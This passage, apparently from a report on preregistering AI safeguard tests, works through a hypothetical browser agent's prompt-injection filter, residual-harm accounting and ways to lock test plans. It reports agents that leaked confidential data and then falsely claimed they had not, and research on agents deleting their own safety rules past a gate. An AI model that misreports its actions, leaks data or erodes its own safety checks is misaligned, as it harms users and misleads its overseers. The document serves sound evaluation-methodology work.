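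These benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and none tests whether an agent sends a customer's mail to a stranger. The shifts of 5 or 20 points therefore can't serve as estimates for the browser filter. The study also had a conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, the drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points and still highly significant, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant.

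### How the registered plan went wrong

The sycophancy questions in the study's registered plan came from a published collection by Anthropic. They had already been used in early data collection when Gringras realised that they didn't test a safety property. The questions asked for facts about AI, such as whether the model has a self-attention mechanism. A wrong answer to such a question shows that the model is misinformed, rather than that it is flattering the user.

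Gringras added a new set of sycophancy questions in an addendum to the registration and kept the old set as a comparison unrelated to safety. The change was sensible and disclosed, but the sycophancy results deserve somewhat less trust because they were not part of the original plan. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because map-reduce scored significantly worse in all 18 versions of the primary analysis, including the 6 that left sycophancy out.

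Gringras also departed from the registered plan by adding a sixth model, replacing the registered statistical model with a simpler one, and running far fewer alternative analyses than planned. A configuration error also limited the scaffolded runs to half the registered output length. A separately registered follow-up was supposed to use fresh questions, but it reused 600 from the main study and left out the registered tests, so Gringras calls its results descriptive.

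The most instructive departure from the plan was in an earlier version of the paper, which scored refusals with the keyword rule instead of the registered judge. Over 11,622 responses, the two methods agreed only weakly, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The current version returns to the registered judge. Although registration did not stop Gringras from using the wrong rule, the plan recorded the right one. Without the plan, the keyword rule would have looked like any other reasonable choice.

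### Whether developers actually select results

The evidence so far shows that selection could change a safety score, but not that any developer has selected one. The best evidence that selection happens comes from rankings of model capability.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. It found that a handful of developers could privately test several variants of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like, without telling the public. Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper concluded that letting developers publish only their best score biased the ranking.

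This is the five-attack-sets problem on a larger scale. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants presumably did differ, so part of any gain would be real, and a company has good reason to test several and release the best. The bias comes from publishing the winner's score on the same test that was used to pick it. The browser company would introduce the same bias if it tried several settings of its filter on one set of attacks and then published the lowest rate.

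Developers also choose which benchmarks to publicise. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared in just one release. The most popular, a mathematics test, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models.

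None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, and Baack and colleagues specifically mention that none tested for prompt injection. But they left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers usually report such tests, so their findings cover what developers advertise rather than what they measure. The variety of benchmarks shows that developers have no common list from which an omission would stand out. It doesn't prove that developers hid bad results, since a company that launches a coding model has an honest reason to talk about coding.

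For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keywords and an automated screen cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16 percent of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 12 percent chose their questions solely because they were easy to get, and another 27 percent did so in part. Nearly half of the definitions the papers gave for what they measured were contested, which Bean and colleagues say is common for safety concepts such as "harmlessness".

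*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, rightly cautions that the 16 percent figure doesn't make every reported difference noise. The figure isn't evidence of selection either, since a researcher can leave out a statistical test without having tried several analyses. But the omission makes selection harder to notice. In the five-sets example, a 95 percent confidence interval around the lucky result of two successes in 100 would run from about 0.2 to 7 percent. That interval would show readers that the true rate could easily be 5 percent, which they couldn't tell from "2 percent" alone.

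Developers' safety reports have often omitted the standard used to judge the results. In 2025, OpenAI said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't explain which test result would have shown that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and published six multiple-choice results without a human comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its Claude 4 tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. Without a published threshold, a company can decide that almost any result is acceptable after seeing it. These companies may have set firm thresholds internally, but outsiders couldn't check.

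The same reports show how much the number of attempts can affect a score. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt per task on a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. The test measured a potentially dangerous ability, so the higher score was less reassuring and the correction was hardly self-serving. Anyone who read only the first report would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

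Outsiders sometimes get higher scores than the developer. On part of another research test, the independent evaluator METR had scored an older Claude model at 0.51, while Anthropic reported 0.21 for it. Anthropic says the two scores aren't directly comparable. The gap may reflect different tools or less effort spent getting the model to perform, and it doesn't show that Anthropic looked at several scores and published the lowest.

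There is good evidence that selection could change the result of a safeguard test, but little direct evidence of how often it does. Auditors of medical trials could count switched outcomes by comparing published papers with registered plans. Hardly any safeguard test has a registered plan, so nobody can make the same count. The shortage of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that selection is rare.

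## Choosing the harm that remains as the primary outcome

A registered plan can name residual harm as its primary outcome only if it specifies what counts as a harm, who suffers it and how to count it. Safety engineers worked through much of this long before AI agents existed.

### Residual risk in safety engineering

Makers of medical devices follow the international standard ISO 14971. Its third edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Its definitions of risk and residual risk are close to NIST's.

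For the browser agent, the hazard is a web page with hidden instructions. The hazardous situation begins when the agent opens that page while logged in to a customer's email account, and the harm occurs when a stranger receives the customer's email.

ISO 14971 leaves manufacturers to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. They must write their criteria into the risk management plan, along with their method for judging the overall residual risk. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who led the working group on the standard, writes that this helps keep the later evaluation objective. The argument for preregistration is much the same.

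If the overall residual risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to add controls, change the device or narrow its intended use. If none of that works, it must abandon the device, as BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains. The manufacturer must also tell users about any significant residual risks. Another clause of ISO 14971 covers risks that arise from the controls themselves. An AI filter creates such a risk when it blocks a customer's legitimate work.

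### A monthly account for the browser agent

For an agent, the simplest way to count residual harm is:

expected harmful acts = uses × share of uses that meet the hazard × success rate with the safeguard on

Suppose the browser company's customers run 10 million sessions a month, and 1 session in 10,000 contains an injection, so 1,000 sessions a month are attacked. If attacks succeed 30 percent of the time with the filter off and 2 percent with it on, the filter cuts the number of harmful acts from 300 a month to 20.

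The filter also blocks some harmless sessions. If it blocks 0.5 percent of them, customers lose about 50,000 sessions a month, or roughly 180 for every harmful act prevented. That may be worthwhile, since a blocked session might waste a few minutes and a leaked inbox could lead to someone losing a job. But the company can't show this if it reports only attacks. The true rate may also be higher than 0.5 percent. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested a safety system that wrongly blocked 2 of 97 harmless tasks. At that rate, the browser company's customers would lose about 200,000 sessions a month.

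The formula assumes that each attacked session contains one attack, and that real attackers are about as good as the tester. A more elaborate version, in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm despite the controls, and the average severity of that harm. The first two factors together replace the success rate in the simpler formula. Separating them shows whether the agent resisted the injection or a confirmation step caught it afterward. Nobody has yet tested whether this proposed framework improves decisions.

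*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) multiplies five factors, including the threat's frequency and severity, and divides the result by the strength of the controls. It's hard to say what a control strength of 2 or 5 would mean in practice, whereas a tester can count successful attacks. The paper's rule of grading an attack by its final consequence, instead of adding up the steps, is useful, though, because it prevents double counting. An injection that makes the agent open the inbox, search for invoices and forward one would count as a single harmful act.

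### What each way of stating the result hides

The company could truthfully describe the same month in any of these ways:

| Statement | What it hides |
| --- | --- |
| "The filter prevents 93 percent of successful attacks" | 20 attacks a month still succeed |
| "Only 2 percent of attacks succeed" | How many attacks customers meet |
| "99.9998 percent of sessions are free of attack harm" | The figure was already 99.997 percent without the filter |
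| "99.5 percent of harmless sessions run normally" | The filter blocks about 50,000 sessions a month |
| "20 harmful acts a month" | There would be 300 without the filter, and some of the 20 may be much worse than others |

The last statement is incomplete too, but it is the best primary outcome because it describes what happens to customers. If the company's business grew tenfold, the relative reduction would still be 93 percent, but the number of harmful acts would rise to 200 a month. The company should still report the relative reduction as a secondary result, because it is useful for deciding whether the filter is worth its cost.

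Ratios also cause problems when the baseline is zero. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) measure how much an AI model helps someone do harm by dividing the person's performance with the model by their performance without it. If the person could do nothing without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag. Similarly, the percentage reduction in successful attacks is undefined if no attack succeeds with the filter off, but the tester can still report how many succeeded with it on.

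### Severity levels or one total

A plain count of harms doesn't show how bad they were, and neither does a single total of "security incidents". Van Vroonhoven's example of a risk chart has four levels of severity, from minor to fatal, and five of probability. Manufacturers can grade damage such as unauthorised access to data. The browser company might use three levels: a nuisance the customer can reverse in a minute, a loss that takes real effort to reverse, and a loss nobody can reverse.

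*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also ties severity to reversibility, discounting the size of a harm by the chance that someone will detect it in time and repair it. But it warns that a capable attacker will hide the evidence and try to outpace the repair, so recovery becomes less likely as the damage grows. Srivastava is stricter and grades a consequence by how bad it could be, without lowering the grade because a control exists.

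If testers combine the harm levels into one weighted total, they can choose the winner by setting the weights after seeing the results. Suppose one filter lets through 20 minor harms a month, and another lets through 5 minor harms and 1 severe one. If a severe harm counts as 10 minor ones, the second filter has the lower total, 15 against 20. If it counts as 20, the first does, 20 against 25. Srivastava declines to produce a composite score, and suggests estimating the probability of harm at or above a stated level. The browser company could similarly make its primary outcome the number of harmful acts at level two or above, and publish the full breakdown beside it.

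Most safety benchmarks ignore severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 166 (79 percent) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to measure risk as engineers do, by combining likelihood and severity.

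In a worked example, they multiply failure rate, prevalence and severity to estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. They assume that about 1 percent of adversarial prompts succeed, that 1 percent of queries are adversarial, and that 1 violation in 1,000 leads to a court case. With about 3 million queries a year and a typical award of about $30,000, the expected cost is around $10,000 a year. But the court awards they used varied widely, with a main range of $345 to $2.9 million. Using the ends of that range would give an expected cost of about $100 or nearly $1 million a year. A single expected cost doesn't show that spread, which is another reason to report severity levels separately.

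### Harm to the user or to others

Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system that caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark where someone uses an agent to commit crimes against other people. It caught only 4 of 27 attacks in another benchmark, where injected instructions turn the agent against whoever deployed it. A company that published only the first result would seem to have solved the problem.

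Attacks on the agent's owner aren't necessarily harder to spot. Zhang and Jiang also ran an ordinary language model on both benchmarks, and it caught 62.7 percent of the first kind and 59.3 percent of the second. They conclude that their own system's rules were too closely tied to one set of tools. Twenty-seven attacks is a small sample, but the gap in their system's results is large enough to show that a plan should list the possible victims. For the browser agent, these include the customer, the company, and anyone who receives a fraudulent message from the customer's account.

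### Leaks in ordinary use

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of data leakage in routine office and personal tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 tasks, such as onboarding an employee, handling a refund and booking a flight. The files and databases used in these tasks also contained passwords, health details, internal notes and other material the agents weren't supposed to pass on.

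The institutes tested three unnamed models. Each institute built its own test software and ran every model 10 times on every task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and also judged the results, using a list of specific yes-or-no questions for each task. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3 percent of the questions in Singapore's runs and 95.6 percent in Korea's.

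Depending on the model, the set of tasks and the software, agents did the whole job correctly and handled all the data safely in only 15 to 58 percent of runs, though they met 80 to 100 percent of the individual safety criteria. One model met 80 percent of the safety criteria on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's software, but only 52 percent of its runs were free of safety failures. The share of runs with a safety failure is the better measure of residual harm, because meeting the other criteria doesn't help a customer whose password has leaked.

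Agents could complete a task correctly and still behave unsafely. In one task, a customer asked about a late delivery and pressed the agent for confidential supplier details. In all of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion but failed at least one safety criterion.

The tasks weren't a sample of real traffic, so these figures don't show how often deployed agents leak data. But ordinary leaks could easily outnumber successful attacks. Suppose 1 percent of the browser agent's sessions involve confidential material, and the agent leaks it in 1 percent of those. That would be 1,000 leaks a month, 50 times as many as the injections that get past the filter. The filter would stop none of these leaks, because it looks for injected instructions. The company can reasonably test the filter only against injections, but then it shouldn't present the result as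 the whole agent's residual harm.

### Judging by actions and the final state

In one refund task, the agent correctly reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the flags to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. In a flight-booking task, an agent said it could see a payment confirmation, although the browser had not shown one. It then added the unconfirmed flights to a real calendar. A tester who relied on either agent's account would have recorded a success.

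Baek and colleagues therefore recommend judging a run by what the agent sent and the state its tools recorded. For the browser agent, the tester would check the outgoing mail, the shop's orders and the payment records. These checks also catch harm the agent did not notice.

Some agents avoided a leak only because they never got far enough to cause one. An agent that had to summarise software issues without revealing secrets read only the titles. The judge called this safe, but a human reviewer said that the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove secrets. The institutes marked criteria as "not applicable" when the agent never reached the relevant step, and left them out of the safety score. For one model, this removed 67 of 350 criteria. The model failed 56 criteria, which is 20 percent of the 283 it reached, or 16 percent of all 350.

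A run that never reaches the dangerous step causes no leak, so it belongs in an estimate of today's residual harm. But a more capable model might reach that step more often, so the tester should also report how many runs never reached it.

The test software also affected the results. On the same Singapore tasks, one model was fully correct and safe in 58 percent of runs with Singapore's software and 35 percent with Korea's, even though both institutes used the same judge model and criteria. A registered plan should therefore specify the software as well as the tasks.

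### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Residual harm describes the agent with its safeguards working. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, from the research group FAR.AI, give a further reason to test models without safeguards too, which is that attackers may find a way around them. They distinguish four combinations of results:

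| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Perhaps safe now, but needs better safeguards before it becomes more capable |
| **Has dangerous abilities** | Perhaps safe behind a controlled service, if the company protects the model's weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

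A company can't distinguish the rows if it tests only with safeguards on, or the columns if it tests only with them off.

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

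OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45 percent. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10 to 15 percent. If the limit for dangerous accuracy is 60 percent, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might have been acceptable behind a controlled service. If the limit is 80 percent, all four might have been acceptable. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen and colleagues call their limits arbitrary and say that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation. With only 39 requests, the difference between 10 and 15 percent is about two answers. The case study still shows how much the conclusions depend on the limit, which is a reason for a company to register its own in advance.

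One objection is that a company needs only one convincing argument for safety, either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses to use them. Bowen and colleagues reply that companies also have to plan for more capable models and for safeguards that fail. This reply is persuasive for the browser agent, because customers now face 20 harmful acts a month but would face 300 if an update broke the filter.

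### How often hazards occur

Outsiders can run attacks on an agent, but usually only its developer has any idea how many sessions involve a real attack. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate or check the monthly total.

Public data can sometimes help estimate how common harmful requests are. Yu and colleagues combined models' refusal rates with WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81 percent) and requests involving violence or extremism (85 percent). But requests for sexual content were far more common in WildChat, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about ten times higher for sexual content. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample. It also doesn't measure how many web pages contain hidden instructions.

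Another reply is to publish the account for several possible hazard rates:

| Share of sessions attacked | Harmful acts a month, filter off | Harmful acts a month, filter on | Harmless sessions blocked per act prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 2 | about 1,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 20 | about 180 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 200 | about 18 |

Readers can then pick the row they believe, and whether the filter is worth having may depend on which one they pick. The success rate of 2 percent and the roughly 50,000 blocked sessions are the same in every row. An outside tester could check the success rate in a mock shop, and the company could estimate the second figure by reviewing a sample of blocked sessions.

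Developers' hazard estimates are also less reliable than the objection implies. The company's logs mostly record the attacks that the filter recognised, so its estimate will probably be too low. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that harmful actions are rare and that attackers try to make past rates misleading. The company should therefore register its hazard estimate before the test. Otherwise, it could cut the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 after seeing the results, which would reduce the projected number of harmful acts from 20 to 2.

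With these replies, outsiders can check the primary outcome, the number of harmful acts per 1,000 attacked sessions at each level of severity. They still don't have a reliable monthly total, which is a forecast based on a stated assumption.

### The penalty for attacking hard

Suppose the browser company hires better attackers, whose attacks succeed 20 percent of the time with the filter on, up from 2 percent. Its estimate of harmful acts rises from 20 to 200 a month. A competitor that has the same filter but tests it with weaker attackers will look ten times safer.

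This is a serious problem, but reporting the relative reduction wouldn't solve it. If the better attackers succeed 80 percent of the time with the filter off, the reduction falls from 93 to 75 percent, so the careful company looks worse on that measure too.

Bowen and colleagues treat the result with safeguards on as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because testers can't find every attack. Yu and colleagues likewise suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. Readers who took this advice would not mistake a low figure from a weak test for proof of safety. But nobody has good evidence for how large the margin should be for an agent. A company that tests thoroughly would also gain little if the same margin applied to a competitor that tests less thoroughly.

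Publishing the success rate with the filter off helps somewhat more, because readers can see that an attack set is weak if it rarely works even on the unprotected agent. But they still can't tell from that rate whether the attackers designed their methods to get past this particular filter. Two companies could both report a 30 percent success rate with the filter off, even if only one had seriously tried to beat its own filter.

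The objection is therefore a good reason not to rank companies by figures from their own tests. A fair ranking would need an outside tester to put the same effort into attacking each product. The objection is much weaker when residual harm is the primary outcome of a single test meant to decide whether to release the agent. A company that attacks its own filter harder gets a worse figure, but it also learns about harm that its customers would otherwise have discovered.

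## Writing, locking and amending the test plan

The browser company has chosen its primary outcome, the number of harmful acts per 1,000 attacked sessions at each level of severity. Before anyone runs the test, its test plan has to settle every other choice that could change that number. The company then has to lock the plan in a way outsiders can check, and decide how to handle changes it didn't foresee.

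### The plan, item by item

Vaccaro offers a template for registering experiments with AI agents. Vaccaro designed it for behavioural studies, so a safeguard test needs a few extra entries, above all for the version of the safeguard and the rule for release. The browser company's plan might contain these lines, with details invented for the example:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, accessed 2–13 March; at most 40 steps and one retry per run |
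| Scaffold | Browser build 310, with the confirmation step on, as it is for new customers |
| Safeguard | Filter version 2.3, at the blocking threshold intended for release |
| Scenarios | 1,000 attack scenarios, each run once, which an outside firm writes after the company locks the plan; 2,000 harmless sessions |
| Judge | A fixed rule checks outgoing mail, orders and payments; a language model grades severity, using the attached prompt; two people grade any case it refuses |
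| Exclusions | Rerun if the mock shop crashes before the agent opens the injected page; score every other run by its final state |
| Primary outcome | Runs with a harmful act at severity level two or above, per 1,000 attack runs |
| Analysis | Exact binomial upper bound, one-sided, at 95 percent confidence |
| Decision rule | Do not release if the upper bound exceeds 30 per 1,000 |
| Secondary results | The same rate with the filter off; harmless sessions blocked; attack runs that never reached the injected page |
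| Pilot record | 14 filter settings and 3 judge prompts, tried on 600 older scenarios |

Providers may change how a model behaves without changing its name, so Vaccaro asks for the exact version, the date of access, the sampling settings, and the limits on text, time and retries. If the weights are public, the plan should also include their hash and say whether anyone has compressed them. It should describe the filter in the same detail.

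The plan has to name the model and the safeguard together, because a result for one pairing may not hold for another. In *Masked Erosion*, an agent that had lost three of its four written safety rules misused other people's credentials in 2.5 percent of runs with its usual model and 57.5 percent of runs with a weaker one.

Vaccaro wants the plan to include prompts word for word, since small changes in wording can shift behaviour. For the browser test, this means including both the agent's standing instructions and the judge's marking instructions. The plan also has to name the judge model's version and specify what happens when judges disagree or a judge refuses to answer.

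Excluding runs requires the same care. If the mock shop crashes before the agent opens the injected page, no attack took place, and a rerun is reasonable. If it crashes later, the agent may already have sent the customer's mail to a stranger, so excluding the run could hide a harm.

The pilot record covers what the company tried before it wrote the plan. Vaccaro asks for the number of prompts and models tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it because the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer. The browser company tried 14 filter settings on 600 old scenarios, so the setting it chose probably suits those scenarios unusually well, which is a good reason to test it on new ones.

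If the company also wants to claim that the filter works in several configurations, say with the confirmation step on and off, it has to list every configuration beforehand and report them all. As Vaccaro points out, results from three models named in advance are much stronger evidence than results from the three that "worked" out of six. The company also has to state in the plan how it will combine the results. For a safeguard, the highest harm rate among the settings that customers can choose seems the natural summary.

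Some decisions have to wait for data, and Vaccaro allows for this if the researcher writes the decision rule first. In one example, the researcher switches to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 percent. The browser company could use such a rule to guard against weak attacks. It might run the first 100 scenarios with the filter off and, if fewer than 10 attacks succeed, ask the outside firm for a harder set. Because nobody would have seen a result with the filter on yet, the company couldn't use the change of scenarios to improve its score.

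### The rule for release

The upper bound in the decision rule is the highest true rate that would still produce a result this low at least 5 percent of the time. In a test of 1,000 runs with a limit of 30 per 1,000, the filter passes only if 20 or fewer runs end in a serious harm.

A rule based on the upper bound is stricter than one based on the observed rate, especially when the test is small. Suppose the true rate is 50 per 1,000 and the company makes only 100 runs. Under the observed-rate rule, it has about a 26 percent chance of passing with a rate of 30 per 1,000 or less. Under the upper-bound rule, it passes only if no attack succeeds, which has about a 0.6 percent chance of happening.

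The rule can also reject a good filter. If the true rate is 20 per 1,000, well below the limit, the filter has a 13 percent chance of passing a test of 100 runs, 56 percent with 1,000 runs, and about 99 percent with 4,000. The company therefore has a reason to run a large test, and should do this calculation before settling on 1,000 runs. These figures assume that the scenarios are independent, and a thousand variations on a dozen tricks would provide much less information than a thousand independent scenarios.

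The choice of 30 as the limit doesn't come from statistics. With the company's earlier estimate of 1,000 attacked sessions a month, this limit means accepting up to 30 serious harms a month, and the company should explain in the plan why that is tolerable. Registration wouldn't stop a company from setting a limit of 200 and passing easily, but everyone could see that the company had chosen that limit and when.

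### What each kind of lock proves

Researchers can lock a plan in several ways, which differ in what they let an outsider check.

Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted provide a third-party record of the plan's date. Researchers on both platforms can publish the plan immediately or keep it private until they are ready (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*). A private registration gives the same evidence of the date once it becomes public. But a company could register five plans privately and release only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, it should announce each registration at the time, even if it keeps the contents private.

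A company can also publish a hash of the plan, which lets it show later that the plan hasn't changed without giving anyone the plan in advance. It posts the hash where others will record the date. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the plan is short, the company should add some random text before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess the contents by hashing likely versions. It also has to keep the exact file, because nobody can check the hash without it.

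A hash that stays inside the company shows much less. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the researchers hashed several predictions before collecting the relevant data and stored the hashes in their own project repository. They call these "local records, not a third-party registry". Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing dated forms to a code repository could be a light and effective form of registration. This is convenient, but whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history, including the dates.

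The company could also deposit the plan with an outside evaluator, who can read the secret parts, run or watch the test, and compare the result with the plan. This gives more protection than a date alone, but the public has to trust the evaluator, which is harder if the company pays the evaluator and decides whether to rehire them.

Any of these methods can lock in a bad plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use the word "preregistration" whether or not reviewers have assessed the plan. Of these locks, only review before results exist ensures that somebody judges whether the test is worth running. Results-blind review is a weaker version, in which the results may already exist but reviewers don't see them. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a meeting on experiments in search and information access, recommends results-blind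 review first, then a trial of acceptance before data collection.

| Lock | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public registration | The plan's contents and date | Whether the plan is any good |
| Embargoed registration | The same, after the embargo | Whether the company registered other plans and never released them |
| Published hash | That the revealed file existed when the hash appeared | The contents until then, and whether there were other hashes |
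| Deposit with an evaluator | The evaluator's account of the plan and the test | Whether the evaluator is independent |
| Review before results | That reviewers approved the design without seeing results | Whether the company followed it, unless they check again |

None of these locks proves that the company had not already run the test. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier. The browser company's plan has better protection because the outside firm writes the scenarios only after the lock, so the company can't have tested its filter against them beforehand.

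### Registering a plan with secret test items

Registration requires a developer to commit to its attack scenarios, but the developer does not have to publish them. Developers have good reasons to keep the scenarios secret. Attackers could learn from them, and the next model might train on them, which would make the test useless.

The public part of the plan can give the number of scenarios, who writes them, the rule for choosing them, and the mix of attack types. The company can add a hash of the scenario file as soon as the file exists, before the first run. If it draws the scenarios from a larger secret pool, it can hash the pool and let an outsider choose the random seed that determines the draw.

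Hashing each scenario separately is even better. After the test, an outsider can pick 50 of the 1,000 scenarios at random, and the company can reveal only those. If all 50 match their hashes and look like serious attacks, the rest probably do too. The company can then retire the revealed scenarios and reuse the others, but only to test a filter that its engineers haven't adjusted in response to those scenarios.

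### Changing the plan

A company that never amended its test plans would sometimes have to run a test it knew was broken. Whether an amendment is acceptable depends mainly on what the testers had seen when they made it.

If researchers need to change a registered plan before collecting any data, they can register a new version. If they have started collecting data but have not looked at any outcomes, they can usually repair a fault, such as a mock shop that rejects every payment card, without biasing the result. If they have seen outcomes, they should report the original analysis first and the revised one beside it, marked as exploratory. OpenAI's researchers did not call a registered forecast confirmatory after they had corrected its inputs. Gringras registered an addendum when some questions turned out to measure the wrong thing.

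Every amendment should state the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and how many results the testers had seen. The registry or the outside evaluator should date it, not the company, as with the original plan. In the browser test, an entry might read: "Version 1.1. The judge's prompt now counts a message saved in the outbox as sent. We had completed 250 runs and seen no severity grades." The final report should link to both versions and give the primary outcome under each, if it can still be determined under the old rule.

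Amending the plan is harder when the safeguard changes. Suppose that after 400 of the 1,000 runs, the company's engineers discover that the filter ignores text in image captions. They fix it and call the new filter version 2.4. The company can't combine the 400 old runs with 600 new ones, because the total would not measure either version. It also shouldn't rerun the same 400 scenarios as its main test, since the engineers have just learned from them. The company needs to test version 2.4 on 1,000 new scenarios and include the unfinished result for version 2.3 in its report.

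Repeated testing also gives a filter more chances to pass by luck. A filter with a true rate of exactly 30 per 1,000 has about a 3 percent chance of passing any one test. If the company makes ten changes that don't improve the filter and runs a new test after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 29 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of full tests or divide the 5 percent error rate among them, so that with ten tests each is allowed 0.5 percent. At the least, the company should publish how many full tests it ran.

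If customers are losing money to an attack that the new filter stops, the company should install the filter immediately, without waiting for a test on 1,000 new scenarios. But it can't advertise the old test result as applying to the new filter.

### What machine-learning researchers have tried

In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) described a pilot at NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences. They objected that journals and conferences reward only positive results, so researchers leave out failures and other groups unknowingly repeat them. In the pilot, reviewers judged the argument and the experimental plan before there were any results, as with registered reports in psychology. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues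 repeated the exercise in 2021 after a number of requests.

The 2021 organisers' site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Authors had about five months after the workshop to submit their results for a second review, which was to check for a "good-faith attempt" at the planned experiments. This is a looser constraint than comparing a paper with its plan line by line. According to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, the published volume contains only three results papers. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere or given up. Accepting proposals in advance didn't get most of the results into the volume, but anyone can see which ones are missing because the proposals are public.

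Hofman and colleagues tested a two-stage form for prediction studies. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the data, the outcome and the measure of success. Before testing it, the researcher records the finished model, says whether anyone has already used the test data, and lists any "plan adjustments". Six PhD students used the form in 90-minute sessions while predicting teenage depression from survey data.

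Several students had trouble committing to one approach. Some listed options instead, and the researchers had to remind them to choose before training. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

Hofman and colleagues then asked each student what they would do if the test result was disappointing. Half described going back to the test data after changing the model, which would bias the reported accuracy unless they disclosed it. This was a hypothetical question to six people, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the form helps. But it suggests that filling in a form may not teach researchers why they should use the test data only once, which the browser company's engineers would also need to understand.

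*Masked Erosion* provides the most detailed record of failed predictions. It studies agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite only if it passes an automatic check, or gate. When safety rules overlap, an agent can delete one without any visible increase in harm, so the gate may let the deletion through. The researchers ran 411 of these self-improvement loops in several rounds. Before each round, they froze and hashed the analysis code, which they then used to determine whether each prediction had held.

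Of 177 predictions, 113 came true, 49 did not, and 9 were partly right. The researchers could not score the remaining 6. Half of the 14 tests behind the main claims failed. In one, the researchers predicted that a strict gate would lose protection in more loops as a safety rule became more costly to keep. They ran six loops at each of five rising cost levels, and the gate lost protection in 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of them. The drop from 6 to 4 broke the predicted pattern, so the test counted as a failure, although the overall trend was clear.

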